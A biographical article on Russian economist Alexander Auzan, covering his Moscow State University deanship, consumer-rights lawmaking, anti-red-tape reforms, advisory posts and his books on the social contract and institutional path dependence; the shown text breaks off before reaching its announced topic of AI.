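# Alexander Auzan: academic career, public roles, books and path to the debate on AI

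## Studies, teaching and the deanship at Moscow State University

Alexander Auzan (Александр Аузан), born in Norilsk in 1954, is a Russian economist and the president of the economics faculty of Moscow State University (MSU). He became president in December 2026, after fourteen years as dean, and still runs the faculty's department of applied institutional economics. Outside the university, he helped start Russia's consumer associations, founded a research institute, sat on government councils and wrote popular books on economics. In recent years he has also often spoken about digital platforms and AI. Most of this work draws on institutional economics.

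Besides paying rent, a person renting a flat may spend evenings on viewings, pay an agent's fee, argue over who repairs the boiler and worry that the landlord will keep the deposit. Economists call these transaction costs. They are the costs of exchange, such as finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them, as distinct from the costs of production. They depend largely on institutions, which are the rules a society is prepared to follow, together with whatever makes people follow them. For example, the rule that a tidy tenant gets the deposit back becomes an institution when it is backed by a court or the landlord's fear of losing a good reputation. New institutional economics, the school of Ronald Coase, Douglass North and Oliver Williamson, explains economic results by rules and transaction costs. According to this school, two cities with the same houses and incomes can have very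 different rental markets because people can rely on a signed lease in only one of them.

Auzan also distinguishes formal from informal institutions by who enforces them, a distinction he takes from a textbook he edited and repeats in a lecture published in *Миссия университета* ("The Mission of the University"; Auzan, 2013). A formal institution has a specialised guarantor, such as a court or an inspectorate, while an informal one may be enforced by anyone who thinks the rule should hold.

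### From political economy to institutions

By his own account, Auzan failed the faculty's entrance exam in 1972 and promised himself that he would get in the next year and one day become a professor there. He was admitted, and *Alexander Auzan*, a short online biography, lists his subsequent degrees and posts. In 1977, while still a student, he began teaching at the faculty's Economics and Mathematics School for school pupils. He graduated in 1979, took the candidate degree (the first of the two Soviet research degrees, close to a PhD) in 1982, and directed the pupils' school from 1982 to 1988. He became an assistant in the department of political economy in 1983, senior lecturer in 1987, associate professor in 1989 and professor in 1993. In 2002 he became head of the department of applied institutional economics.

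The date of his second degree, Doctor of Sciences, is uncertain. The same biography gives 1991, while another account dates his thesis defense to 1994. The earlier year fits the rest of his career better, since Russian economists normally earned this doctorate before becoming professors, though there were exceptions.

The change of department was also a change of subject. Soviet political economy was a branch of Marxism. Its scholars studied who owned the means of production and what laws of development followed from that, and they treated the planned economy as a system with its own logic. In *Кадровый голод?* ("A Shortage of Cadres?"), a polemic in the nationalist newspaper Zavtra, Alexei Goncharov (2026) credits Nikolai Tsagolov with building an original school at MSU around the method of studying a socialist economy. An institutional economist starts instead with people who have limited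 knowledge and make deals under rules they did not choose, and asks what each deal costs them. The economist can then compare the state and the plan with other arrangements.

In the 2013 lecture, Auzan argued that transaction costs work like friction and never fall to zero, so no blueprint for society, whether socialist, liberal, conservative, Orthodox or Muslim, gets built as designed. He concluded that people can only keep weighing imperfect scenarios against each other. This was a lot to give up for someone who had spent nearly two decades in a department of political economy, though perhaps he did not give up all of it. The fields that the daily Kommersant lists for him in *Аузан встретился с Мальцевым перед передачей полномочий декана экономфака МГУ* (2026) include the methodology of economic theory and models of industrial societies, which would have suited the old department, as well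 as consumer behaviour and the institutions of Russian civil society.

Many of his colleagues took a different path. In the 1990s, according to Goncharov, the faculty taught mainly from translated textbooks, above all the American *Economics: Principles, Problems and Policies*, and Soviet political economy all but disappeared from the programme. Institutional economics was a third option, because it uses Western economic terms but does not assume the frictionless market of the introductory textbook. The faculty now treats it as part of its own history, and the first chapter of its collection *Идеи эконома* (2021) describes how institutional analysis took shape in Russia. In *Институциональный аспект эволюции научных школ*, Auzan and Alexander Kurdin (2022) studied how schools of thought develop, using the faculty as their case. One obstacle they name is adverse selection of universities,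 in which customers who cannot judge quality end up driving out the better suppliers.

### Acting dean, then dean

Kommersant dates Auzan's leadership of the faculty from 2012, while the faculty's own page on him, *Editor-in-chief*, dates his deanship from 2013. Both dates are defensible. In the 2013 lecture, Auzan said he was appointed on 19 November 2012. But he was still acting dean when he approved the decisions of the faculty's governing council meeting of 31 May 2013, according to minutes from the MSU Faculty of Economics (2013), and he remained so at the end of June. The council did not consider his nomination for the full post until 29 November 2013, when it also backed his development programme for 2014–2018, according to a further set of minutes from the MSU Faculty of Economics (2013). He had therefore run the faculty for a year before he stood for election. If "2013" refers to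 the vote, it took place in the last weeks of that year.

Vasily Kolesov, the previous dean, approved the November decision as the faculty's president. Auzan moved to the same honorary-sounding post thirteen years later.

Some of his early work as acting dean was routine administration. In May 2013 the council adopted a statute for the pupils' school he had once directed and gave the school a seat on the council. In June it considered how teaching staff's work was organised, in *Об организации труда профессорско-преподавательского состава* (2013), and told lecturers about a new way to record their hours in the university's computer system. He and colleagues from other universities also held closed seminars on postgraduate study, which a new law was about to turn into a third level of higher education. They had asked the law's drafters the reason for the change, received no answer, and decided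 to work it out themselves.

Auzan planned to build the economics curriculum on the university's strengths in mathematics and science. He argued that Russia trains mathematicians and physicists who can compete with anyone but does much worse with economists, lawyers and journalists, a difference he attributed to culture. MSU had come first in the world in a 2012 Bloomberg ranking for the mathematical training of economists, which he credited to the university's schools of mathematics. He therefore proposed joint master's programmes with the faculty of computational mathematics and cybernetics, and bioeconomics with the biologists. He announced the plan five months after becoming dean, so it is better evidence of his reasoning than of what students were later taught.

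In 2023, the faculty launched "Social Problems and Economic Policy", a course for third-year undergraduates. Angelina Galanina describes it in *Как меняется экономическое образование в России*, in the magazine Expert on 4 December 2026. Students learn how rival schools of economics interpret poverty, inequality and debt.

Auzan also edits the faculty's journal, the economics series of Vestnik Moskovskogo Universiteta (2011), which dates from November 1946 and was appearing every two months in 2011. A speaker's biography for the programmers' conference JPoint, *Aleksander Auzan*, lists him as chair of the federal body that oversees university teaching in economics and management. In that role he attended a meeting on a new national economics textbook on 11 February 2026, along with Valery Fadeev, an adviser to President Putin, as the Financial University reported in *A New Economics Textbook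 Is on Its Way!* (2026). Later that year a textbook for non-economists edited by Fadeev won a prize as economic book of the year, and critics attacked it for neglecting neoclassical theory, the standard account of markets in terms of rational choice and equilibrium. Galanina describes the book as treating markets as products of a country's particular institutions, politics and culture. Institutional economists have long taught something similar, though most of them would not abandon the standard theory.

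### What a university is for

The 2013 lecture is still the fullest account of how Auzan saw the institution he was running. He gave it in response to a public dispute at the end of 2012, when students at the Russian State University of Trade and Economics protested against an attempt to close the university.

Auzan begins with three old models of the university. Adam Smith wanted students to pay their professors, so that demand would shape supply. Napoleon wanted the state to pay for the specialists it needed and to control the universities that trained them. Wilhelm von Humboldt wanted a self-governing community of teachers and students that combined teaching and research. Auzan thinks Smith's idea degenerated in Russia in the 1990s into the view that education is a service like any other, when it is at the very least an investment. He associates Napoleon's idea with the finance ministry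 and its fixed funding norms. He argues that these norms fail because the market is far from perfect: the state is the dominant buyer, a few universities divide the field between them, and students find it very hard to move from one to another.

The remaining model, Humboldt's, is attractive but hard to justify in economic terms. Auzan bases his justification on a 1930 lecture by the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, which he interprets using Herbert Simon's theory that people have only a limited capacity to gather and process information (bounded rationality). On this reading, students need a university because they could not teach themselves. The university's success then depends on choosing and guiding them well, and Auzan puts the students' share in that success at 40 percent. Science is limited too and will never supply a complete and consistent picture of the world, but graduates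 still have to find their way in it. An ideology can fill this gap, as in a liberal, Catholic or Islamic university. But Auzan applies his argument about friction here and concludes that no ideology will work out as designed, so graduates need the habit of weighing several scenarios, which he thinks only a culture can give them.

Auzan therefore answers that a university produces saleable knowledge, as Smith thought, and necessary professions, as Napoleon thought, but also culture, which is a public good. In the terms of his own school, a university makes informal institutions, meaning values and habits that later become the formal rules of politics and trade.

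The last step is the weakest, because the failure of blueprints is a reason to distrust dogma but does not show that universities can change what a society values. For that, Auzan relies on the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's hypothesis that values settle between the ages of 18 and 25, when people are at university. But people of that age are also in military service and first jobs, and those who go to university already differ from those who don't. Auzan hoped that universities might weaken the Russian elite's combination of deference to power and fear of an uncertain future, but he was modest about the timetable and guessed that it would take about twenty years.

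Auzan makes a more original argument against closing bad universities. Economists call education a credence good because buyers cannot establish its quality by inspection. A ministry exam would only teach universities to prepare for the exam, and quality shows later, perhaps when a graduate operates on a patient. Russian schools, he says, produce young people for whom an economy built on raw materials has little use, and the only institutions besides universities ready to take them in are the army and prison. He considers even a poor university better than either, because although it may not train a specialist, it produces members of the middle class, who drive sober, keep money in deposit accounts and live longer. He would therefore keep universities open but sort them, for instance by restricting master's degrees to those that meet a standard, or by dividing universities into leagues. He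 acknowledged that leagues had a drawback, since employers would have to understand that the "first league" was not the top one.

### The Medinsky vote

A research degree is a credence good as well, since hardly anyone outside the field can judge the thesis. In Russia the state's Higher Attestation Commission vouches for the degree. In 2017 the commission had to decide whether Vladimir Medinsky, then culture minister, should keep his doctorate in history. Its expert council on history had called the dissertation "unscientific" and recommended revoking the degree. On 20 October the commission's presidium overruled the experts at a session that Medinsky attended, as Meduza reported in *Russia's culture minister is off the hook for his controversial dissertation* (2017). An unnamed participant said Medinsky received 14 votes, according to The Moscow Times in *Russia's Culture Minister Vladimir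 Medinsky Keeps PhD, Despite Plagiarism Allegations* (2017). The education ministry had the final decision and was already preparing an order in Medinsky's favour.

Press reports named Auzan among the few who wanted to revoke the degree. According to the blog post *Russian Doctorate Corruption* (2017), the decision fell to the presidium's humanities section, which had only two historians, so Auzan had a say even though he is an economist. If the reports are right, he voted against a serving minister while dean of a state faculty, though he acted as a member of a state commission and his vote did not commit the faculty or the university.

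### The handover to Maltsev

On 24 November 2026 Kommersant reported that Auzan would leave the deanship on 1 December and that his deputy, Alexander Maltsev, would take over. Auzan said he wanted to work on "many big and interesting tasks", which he did not name. On the radio, he wished his successor patience and luck. Elvira Nabiullina, the head of Russia's central bank and a graduate of the faculty, said on air that she was glad he was staying and that there would be continuity. By 4 December Galanina was quoting Maltsev as dean.

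Goncharov had attacked the choice in Zavtra two months earlier. Maltsev, aged 40, took his first degrees in Yekaterinburg and at the University of Picardy in France, and Goncharov asked why MSU had failed to produce a successor of its own in all those years. He also found no serious scientific achievements, no monographs or textbooks in the shops, and what he considered a suspicious interest in economists who had emigrated. He suggested that Maltsev's real merit might be a talent for handling performance indicators, which he acknowledged the faculty had tried to resist under Auzan.

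Some of Goncharov's objections are weaker than they look. His article mentions a survey of 77 émigré economists and another of 53 Russian and 170 foreign historians of economic thought, so Maltsev has a research record, though not the kind Goncharov wants. Many universities would consider it an advantage for a dean to come from outside. The question about home-grown successors is fairer, because it concerns what fourteen years of Auzan's leadership produced. Goncharov's deeper complaint is about doctrine. He wants Russian economics to abandon the Western mainstream for "non-market alternatives", and Maltsev, who has headed the department of political economy since November 2024, shows no sign of wanting that.

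Maltsev's remarks to Galanina come closest to a reply, although he does not mention Goncharov. He told her that treating "economics" and "political economy" as warring camps is counterproductive, and that the faculty had never been a "monastery of one theoretical doctrine". Auzan, who began in one camp and became known for work that falls between the two, now heads a department under Maltsev.

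## Consumer organisations, the Social Contract institute and government councils

Auzan's work outside the university grew out of a gap he saw in economics. In the 1970s he asked one of his teachers, Revold Entov, why the subject covered competition and cooperation among firms but not among consumers. Entov replied with an idea from Carl Jung called systematic blindness, in which scientists discard obvious facts that would spoil the structure of their science. Auzan tells the story in *Институциональное проектирование реформ* ("Institutional Design of Reforms", 2007), a summer-school lecture about the reforms he had worked on. An online list of his publications includes a 1987 paper called "The Leninist Idea of Increasing the Role of Consumers in a Planned Economy". By the end of the 1980s he was helping to set up consumer associations.

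Auzan thought consumers lacked bargaining power as well as information. Someone buying a television deals with professionals, and would have to be a lawyer, a marketing specialist and an expert on goods all at once to meet them as an equal. Auzan says most economists saw only a shortage of information and thought a government order to inform customers would fix it, but a label does not give buyers bargaining power.

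Auzan's biography from the MSU Faculty of Economics calls him an initiator of consumer associations and a former member of the bureau of Consumers International, the global federation, but does not say when he served on the bureau or which associations he led. The European University at St. Petersburg's *Aleksandr Auzan* says he co-founded a Russian consumer rights association in the 1990s. The main confederation to emerge from the consumer movement is KonfOP. Consumers International's *International Confederation of Consumer Societies (Konfop)* dates its work from 1991 and lists member organisations in Russia and five other former Soviet republics. KonfOP has lobbied for measures including tobacco control and a personal bankruptcy law.

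### The consumer law of 1992

The Russian parliament adopted a consumer protection act on 7 February 1992, and it took effect that April. Auzan says that he and his colleagues shaped the law, that no government had planned it, and that the deputies who passed it thought it was a dream that would never work. He also says that Russian courts came to apply it more often than any other law except the Civil Code.

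He explains this by comparing what a lawsuit cost a consumer with what it could bring in. The drafters cut the cost almost to zero. Plaintiffs paid no court fee, could choose a court near themselves or near the defendant, and needed no lawyer to apply the 17-page law. A seller who ignored a valid claim owed a penalty of 3 percent of the price for each day of delay, a high rate meant for a year of hyperinflation. When the banks defaulted in 1998, the choice of court mattered more than the other safeguards. Each big bank wanted all its depositors' claims heard in a single court because, Auzan says, a bank can buy one court, but buying them all would be very expensive.

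Consumers could also claim compensation for moral harm, meaning physical and mental suffering, and judges had to decide how much to award. The first Russian court to do so, in early 1992, added 50 percent to the material damages. Other courts copied the figure until the Supreme Court objected that suffering has no connection with the price of the goods. Judges then tied awards to the minimum wage or the plaintiff's salary, and the Supreme Court objected again. Judges gradually learned to ask what the consumer had been unable to do, since a broken television is a greater loss to a housebound disabled person than to someone rich and mobile. In a 1993 case in Tula, a very short man had ordered a door peephole at a special height, but the workmen installed it at the standard height, so he had to fetch a stool whenever the bell rang. His representative argued that each climb humiliated him, and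 the court had to decide how much compensation he should receive for it.

None of this helps people who assume they will lose in court. Auzan and his colleagues therefore picked a few cases, paid all the costs and guided the plaintiffs through the court process. The press reported the judgments, and readers with the same complaint began to sue.

The method's success caused problems. During the banking crisis of 1994–1995, consumers filed so many claims that they paralysed the courts, whose capacity the reformers admitted they had not considered. People who had lost deposits of up to $100,000 were suing without paying a fee. Some tourists enjoyed their holidays and then sued for their money back, and in 1993 the reformers attacked them in a manifesto called "Consumer Extremism" in the magazine Спрос ("Demand"). Later in the decade the reformers supported amendments that reduced consumers'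 advantages. Companies learned to drag cases out for three or four years, until the plaintiff ran out of money or patience. New consumer organisations also lived off the law without having contributed anything to it. Auzan, an institutional economist, says he foresaw opportunism by individuals but not by organisations.

The lecture is the main evidence for Auzan's part in the law, but he says "we" throughout, so his own share is hard to separate. Similar laws were also appearing elsewhere. In *Problems of Consumer Protection in Russia*, Cherstobitov (2001) notes that Ukraine and Kazakhstan had adopted consumer acts in May and June 1991. He adds that the Russian act let anyone injured by a defective product claim damages, even without a contract with the seller or producer. The legal scholar Norbert Reich was more reserved in *Consumer Protection in Countries of Emerging Markets*, calling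 the legislation a hybrid, innovative in some places and elsewhere an attempt to deal with the problems of the day.

Auzan also cites opinion polls. In 2001, Russians trusted consumer societies on product safety more than anyone except the president. In a 2006 poll for the Public Chamber, a state-backed assembly of civic figures, only 1 percent of respondents viewed the societies negatively, but only 29 percent had heard of their work.

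### The institute and the fight against red tape

In 1997 Auzan shifted his attention from how sellers treat consumers to how officials treat firms. By 2007 he was listing the Institute of the National Project "Social Contract" as an affiliation alongside MSU. The name refers to his idea of an exchange of expectations between citizens and the state. The institute was probably founded in 2000, the year the EDGE Funders Alliance directory gives for an unnamed organisation with matching aims. These include bringing together civic initiative, scholarship and business, and assessing the decisions of the state. Auzan's biographies do not say who else founded the institute or who funded it. It was later renamed the Institute of National Projects, and JPoint's 2025 biography calls him its founder and head. From 2005 to 2011 he also headed the Association of Russian Economic Think-Tanks.

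Auzan's group of seven or eight institutional economists, including Polina Kryuchkova and Vitaly Tambovtsev, did much of the work on red tape. The government had treated administrative barriers as a Soviet management habit that better methods would correct. The group concluded that somebody was profiting from the barriers, because they had grown since 1993 and, after a first attempt to lower them in 1995, were higher still by 1997.

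But every rule is a barrier to someone, so to decide which ones to remove, the group compared each rule's benefits with its costs, once for society and once for the private parties. A rule that passes both tests should stay. Registration of medicines passed only the social test. Patients needed it, but the health ministry had handed the job to a body that charged foreign producers $20,000 per medicine, and the work turned out to be a secretary filling in a form. Registration needed to be cheaper, and the price later fell by a factor of seven or eight. Import duties on cars passed only the private test, because they benefited manufacturers but probably cost society more than they brought in.

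The group had already spent two years on a rule that failed both tests. A government decree of May 1997, which took effect in October 1999, required holographic labels on a long and changing list of consumer goods. Its official purpose was safety and record-keeping. The group estimated the potential market for labelling at about $1 billion, which businesses and then their customers would have to pay. The same small company, with ten employees and 10,000 roubles of capital, received the contract twice, first without a tender and then through one. When the decree reached the Constitutional Court in October 2001, Auzan testified about prices, contracts and cash flows. The lawyer Mikhail Barshchevsky objected that this had nothing to do with the legal nature of the dispute, but the presiding judge let Auzan continue. Asked whether it was true that nobody gained from the system, Auzan said he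 could name eight people who did, the company's founders. After eight hours of hearings, the court struck down the decree. The economics faculty later used the case to teach its master's students.

The results in parliament were mixed. The government's first package contained three laws, and Auzan is proudest of the one on inspections. The drafters could not lower firms' costs during an inspection, so they made inspections harder for inspectors to carry out. An inspector who used to drop in on the way home now had to fill in papers and get a senior official's consent, which Auzan says also meant sharing the proceeds. A research centre that had not drafted the law monitored it for the World Bank and found no effect at first, but half a year later firms' spending on inspections had fallen by 20–30 percent. The law on registering companies was elegant but useless. Auzan says lawyers wrote it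 against his advice, and the price of registration doubled from $200 to $400. Two days after it took effect in July 2002, his group sent eight master's students to register a firm, an exercise they called Operation Rhinoceros, and published what happened. The government soon began amending the law.

Auzan calls the second package a defeat. Parliament passed a law on technical standards, but officials sabotaged it for three years, and amendments in May 2007 largely reversed it. A bill to let industries regulate themselves was still stuck after its first reading when he gave the lecture that year. His plan for the car industry made even less progress. In 2003, before a rise in import duties, he proposed to Deputy Prime Minister Boris Alyoshin that buyers of overpriced Russian cars receive an option, because they were in effect lending money to the factories. After seven years the factories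 would repay them in good, cheap cars or, if they could not, in shares. The car makers agreed that the buyers were giving them a loan but refused to put this in writing.

### Seats on government bodies

Auzan had the most influence in the commission on administrative reform. A 2003 presidential decree required state agencies to prove to representatives of universities, business and consumers that their functions were necessary. The state bread inspectorate listed its many useful services. The commission agreed that they were useful but concluded that the market would pay for them, and the inspectorate closed.

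The commission also asked Auzan, as a civilian, to chair a meeting about map-making licences with the General Staff, the mapping service and the FSB, Russia's security service. Russian law kept accurate maps secret and required published ones to be distorted, so GPS navigators were illegal. If the licences were abolished, the officers who guarded the real maps would lose their jobs. Auzan asked how long the generals had left to serve, was told two or three years, and suggested abolishing the licences in 2006. They agreed, and the licences ended on 1 July 2006. He tells this story as a lesson in compensating people who lose from a reform. It is the clearest case of one of his recommendations being adopted as he proposed it.

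Most of the other bodies could only give advice.

| Body | Auzan's role and dates | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential council on civil society and human rights | Member for ten years, to June 2012 | Advise the president, who appoints its members |
| Government commission on administrative reform | Active from 2003; end date unclear | Review agencies' functions and propose closures |
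| Presidential commission on modernisation | Member and head of its advisory working group under President Medvedev | Advise on technology and modernisation |
| Strategy 2020 expert group on the state's role in the economy | Head, 2011–2012 | Propose changes to the government's long-term strategy |
| Presidential Economic Council | Member; created in July 2012 | Draft proposals and assess bills and reforms |
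| State Council commission on economics and finance | Member since 2021 | Help to draft national projects |

Some of Auzan's biographies list old posts as current. The faculty's page does this with the Economic Council, the commission on administrative reform and two councils at the economic development ministry. The World Economic Forum's biography is almost identical but puts the Economic Council in the past tense. JPoint's biography mentions none of the four. It lists his State Council seat as current in 2025, although the commission may have changed its name. A State Council commission for an "effective and competitive economy" met in December 2024, according to the Ministry of Economy of the Republic of Tatarstan's *Key initiatives to reduce the administrative burden on businesses* (2024). Auzan chairs the public expert council of the national project of the same name. The meeting was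 about reducing the administrative burden on businesses, a subject on which he had drafted laws more than twenty years earlier.

In April 2008, a presidential order commended Auzan and other members of the human rights council. In April 2012, he received the Order of Friendship for his work on Strategy 2020.

### A channel for reform, or advice without power

Six weeks after that award, Auzan left the human rights council, saying that ten years was "enough", according to The Moscow Times' *Human Rights Council Resignations Are Normal Rotation* (2012). Others who left that spring were angrier, including Svetlana Gannushkina, who ran a refugee aid group. She resigned over a bill to impose steep fines on demonstrators and said the authorities were doing the opposite of everything the council advised. The council's head, Mikhail Fedotov, called the departures normal rotation. Putin, who had just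 returned to the presidency, appointed a new council of 39 in November, and TASS reported that 15 former members were not on it.

The council's advice had some results. The Moscow Times (2012) reported in May that members credited the Medvedev years with a new department to investigate crimes by the police, the end of a probation period that had kept new judges dependent on their superiors, and the random assignment of court cases. Lyudmila Alexeyeva, the veteran head of the Moscow Helsinki Group, quit in June 2012 over alleged Kremlin interference in appointments but returned in 2015. Tetrault-Farber (2015), in *Russian Human Rights Council*, described her choice as one between powerlessness outside the system and playing on the Kremlin's turf. Activists had faced the same choice since at least 2001, when the Kremlin invited them to a Civic Forum, the subject of a chapter subtitled "to Tango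 or to Sit it Out" in McAuley's *Human Rights in Russia* (2015).

Critics think that civil groups' cooperation with the government changed little. *Activists in the Trap of Anti-Politics* compares Russia with Argentina, where the human rights movement helped create a new democratic culture, and finds the influence of Russian groups "rather marginal". In 2019 Valery Fadeev, later the editor of the prize-winning textbook, took over the council and said that social rights deserved more attention. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2019) concluded that the council was more a presidential body than a human rights body.

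Auzan defends taking part in reforms by saying that people who only comment on them are arguing about the taste of oysters they have never eaten. But he acknowledges that his influence was limited. He says the inspections law passed because it left out the tax authorities and the police, and that established and medium-sized firms gained more from the reforms than new and small ones because they had helped to write them. After the prosecution of the oil company Yukos in 2003 and the government's dismissal in early 2004, business lost its influence and the reforms stalled. In *Общественный договор и гражданское общество* ("The Social Contract and Civil Society", 2005), he called 2003 the point at which Russia could still have chosen to build a social contract.

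His record fits the critics' view better than it may seem to. His advice succeeded when a court could enforce it, when organised businesses wanted it, or when he could easily compensate those who stood to lose, as with the generals and their maps. Advice on elections or demonstrations had no such support, and the people receiving it were the ones who stood to lose. Auzan continued to advise as a member of the Economic Council, which Putin created in July 2012, the month after Auzan left the human rights council. According to Interfax's *Putin creates presidential economic council* (2012), this council was also advisory, and Putin chaired it.

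## Main books: the social contract, institutions and culture

Auzan's books mostly deal with why Russia tends to undo its reforms, a problem he knew from drafting laws. He first looked for the cause in the bargain between citizens and the state, then in rules that outlive their usefulness, and since about 2010 mainly in people's values.

Auzan edited the textbook *Institutional Economics*, which he says in *Культурные коды экономики на макро- и микроуровнях* (2025) was published by his department in January 2005. Book lists often give 2011, the date of a later edition. The popular *Экономика всего* ("Economics of Everything") is usually dated 2013, although its copyright page has 2014. It followed a shorter popular text, *Институциональная экономика для чайников* ("Institutional Economics for Dummies", 2011).

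| Book | First edition | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Institutional Economics* (as editor) | January 2005 | Institutions, for students |
| *Re-establishing the State* | 2006 | The social contract |
| *National Values and Modernisation* | 2010 | Culture |
| *Institutional Economics for Dummies* | 2011 | Institutions, for general readers |
| *Economics of Everything* | 2013 or 2014 | Institutions, for general readers |
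| *Cultural Codes of the Economy* | 2022 | Culture |

### The social contract

Thomas Hobbes and John Locke used the idea of a social contract to ask why anyone should obey a government. In Hobbes, frightened people agree with one another to obey a sovereign who promises them nothing, while in Locke, people set up a government to protect rights they already have and may replace it if it fails. Auzan asks, more practically, what citizens and the state expect of each other at a given moment. In *Revolutions and evolutions in Russia* (2017), he defines the contract as an "exchange of expectations about the content and application of constitutional rules". The state is a party to it, its terms can change within a few years, and it can hold even if it is bad for the country.

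Auzan distinguishes two types of social contract. In a vertical contract, the authorities can take rights away and redistribute them. In a horizontal one, the parties deal with each other more as equals. His main example, in the December 2004 lecture that became "The Social Contract and Civil Society", comes from Douglass North. In the sixteenth century, England and Spain had similar populations, both raised sheep and built overseas empires, and in both the king was fighting parliament over who held which rights. By the nineteenth century, England was the world's leading country and Spain was one of the most backward in Europe, although Spain had taken more wealth from its colonies. North argues that this was because control of taxes happened to end up with parliament in England and with the king in Spain, though nobody in England knew at the time how much this would matter. A Spaniard with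 money did best to spend it before the king took it, while an Englishman could safely save it.

Auzan thinks a vertical contract depends on a habit of mind as well as on force. He says a country will have a vertical contract if its people believe they cannot get the drains in their building repaired without writing to the interior minister and the president. Distrust of their neighbours leads them to trust the country's leaders instead.

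In the lecture, Auzan also explains what he thought Russia lost in 2003. He borrows the American economist James Buchanan's idea that a contract begins with disarmament, once the losses from fighting grow too great, and then moves on to rights. Russia's biggest businessmen reached the first stage in 1994, when they agreed to stop shooting at one another. The second stage raised the question of compensation, because they had bought huge industrial companies with the state's own money. In the summer of 2003, business associations and civic groups drafted a programme called "The New Social Contract". Big business would recognise people's rights as workers, consumers and residents, and would pay for programmes supervised by civic organisations, so that the money did not disappear into the state budget. The parties met ministers in Nizhny Novgorod on 24 October, but only the economic ministers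 discussed the plan. Auzan says the security ministers did not discuss it because they already knew that Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of Yukos, would be arrested the next day.

Auzan sums up each later version of the contract in a formula. The government's reform programme of 2000 offered "taxes in exchange for order", and its flat income tax raised revenue mainly because fewer people evaded it. After the Yukos case this gave way, unannounced, to "loyalty in exchange for stability". Living standards rose by 8 to 10 percent a year between 2002 and 2008, and people left politics to the state, including whether to elect regional governors. His slides for a 2015 talk, *Стратегия-2030*, add an intermediate stage that began in the crisis of 2008–2009, when the state started to pay for loyalty with higher social spending. This arrangement survived the protests of 2011–2012 but strained the budget.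 Under the formula that emerged after 2014, people consume less in exchange for belonging to a superpower. Auzan explains this partly in fiscal terms, arguing that regional budgets were in deficit, growth was fading, and the state made up for slower development with more territory. He still used this formula in 2017.

Auzan argues that few Russians had been ready to pay for a market democracy, whereas most observers say that the country's transition to one failed. In the 1990s neither the government nor the opposition told voters that citizens pay for democracy through taxes. In 1991 people wanted an end to shortages, and they got it, along with the institutions that a consumer society needs, such as consumer credit and the consumer associations Auzan had helped to found.

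David Hume's objection to social contract theories, that people who cannot refuse have not agreed to anything, applies to Auzan's too. Auzan comes close to making it himself. He complains that when the state abolished his generation's choice of pension savings in 2004, it offered compensation but never asked whether he accepted. He still calls this a contract, because the country did not rise up. But people may stay quiet for reasons other than consent, and he gave two in a 2011 debate with the sociologist Boris Dubin, published as *Культурные факторы модернизационной политики*. The middle class was so small that any change looked risky to it, and the groups that wanted change lacked the resources to bring it about. Neither reason involves an exchange. Auzan's formulas describe well what the state offered at different times, but they are weaker evidence of what citizens accepted.

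### Why bad rules last

The textbook starts from the same assumptions as the 2013 lecture on universities, that human reason is limited and transaction costs are unavoidable, and adds that people will cheat if they benefit from it. Auzan calls it the world's first textbook of institutional economics, although Eirik Furubotn and Rudolf Richter had published one in English in 1997. An interactive electronic version came out in 2023.

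The 2011 popular text opens with what Auzan calls a heresy, that firms, states and households do not exist, only different combinations of people. On this view, when someone says the firm's interests require something, the reader should ask whether this means the interests of the managers, the shareholders or some group of workers. Similarly, the simplest explanation of why a bad rule survives is that somebody profits from it, and his group used this explanation against the holographic labels.

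But it does not explain why whole countries stay poor for centuries. Angus Maddison's historical statistics contradicted the economist Armen Alchian's suggestion in the 1950s that better rules would drive out worse ones, so that countries would grow more alike. Auzan told his audience in 2004 that countries fall into three groups by income, and that in 150 years only Japan had climbed from the bottom group to the top. Natural resources do not account for the gaps. He cites a World Bank study of 84 countries in which the rule of law, the risk of expropriation and the quality of the bureaucracy had twice as much influence on income as good economic policy.

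He prefers to explain this by path dependence, which he calls the problem of the rut (колея). The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard layout, which Paul David argued in 1985 was an inferior design that survived because everyone had already learned it. In the lecture, Auzan said the letters spelled the name of a London typewriter company, which is a legend. By 2019 he and two co-authors gave the usual account, that the layout slowed typists down so that the keys would not jam. That account is also disputed, and the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that there was little good evidence that other layouts were better. The idea of path dependence doesn't rely on the keyboard example, but it does require cases where people are clearly stuck with something worse.

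Auzan considers Russia such a case. In the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries it had plenty of land and few people, which should have made labour valuable. Instead the state tied peasants to the land by force, and serfdom and autocracy developed together. Both collapsed in the early seventeenth century and returned after 1613. Both were gone by 1917, but Auzan sees them again in the one-man rule and collective farms of the 1930s. He goes beyond David's definition of path dependence by describing the old mistake as fixed in culture as well as law, with each reinforcing the other.

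This is why he expects revolutions to disappoint. A revolution replaces the formal rules overnight, but habits change slowly, and the gap between them leaves room for both new enterprise and crime. The gap later closes, partly because the formal rules move back towards the habits, so the old order can return. Gradual reform avoids the gap but can go only as fast as the culture changes, which he estimates takes up to 40 years even with deliberate effort.

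In the lecture he compared three explanations of backwardness to doctors at a bedside. Followers of Joseph Schumpeter think the disease is incurable because national identity limits what a country can do, and that Japan escaped only after foreigners forced it open and later occupied it. North thinks patients occasionally recover. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, the optimist, sees a poor country as a few prosperous centres where the law applies, surrounded by communities that live by their own rules, and he wants to base the law on those rules. When an Indonesian minister asked how to find out who owned what, de Soto told him to listen to the dogs, because he had noticed while walking through unfenced rice fields that a different dog barked at each boundary.

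In 2015 and 2017 Auzan proposed a gradual change in which Russia would first stop presenting itself as a military superpower, then develop its territory, and eventually base its economy on its educated people. The first steps would be converting military technology to civilian use, leaving more tax money and power with the regions, and raising direct taxes on individuals while letting them choose how some of the money is spent. He thinks people who notice what they pay will ask what they get for it. Private savings would have to finance much of the change, since in 2014 households held savings worth about 43 percent of GDP, roughly twice what either business or the state could invest. Schools would work on changing values. He cites evidence from East Germany after 1989 suggesting that the first cultural effects would appear after 15 to 20 years and the full change would take about 40. In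 a 2020 talk at the Kropotkin club he estimated that Russia would need about 30 years to get out of the rut, if work began at once.

It is hard to see who would begin to improve the institutions. Auzan himself describes a vicious circle in which the educated people who would demand better institutions emigrate because the existing ones are bad. In the debate with Dubin he said that elites everywhere have little need of good institutions at home, because they can get English schools, German standards and American financial markets in a "world supermarket of institutions". In 2017 he hoped that rulers might act anyway, because a weak economy could not support great-power ambitions and because rich families worry about passing on their property. Both motives are real, but a ruler can also respond to the first by squeezing consumption further, as Auzan's own formula for 2014 describes.

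### Culture as an economic cause

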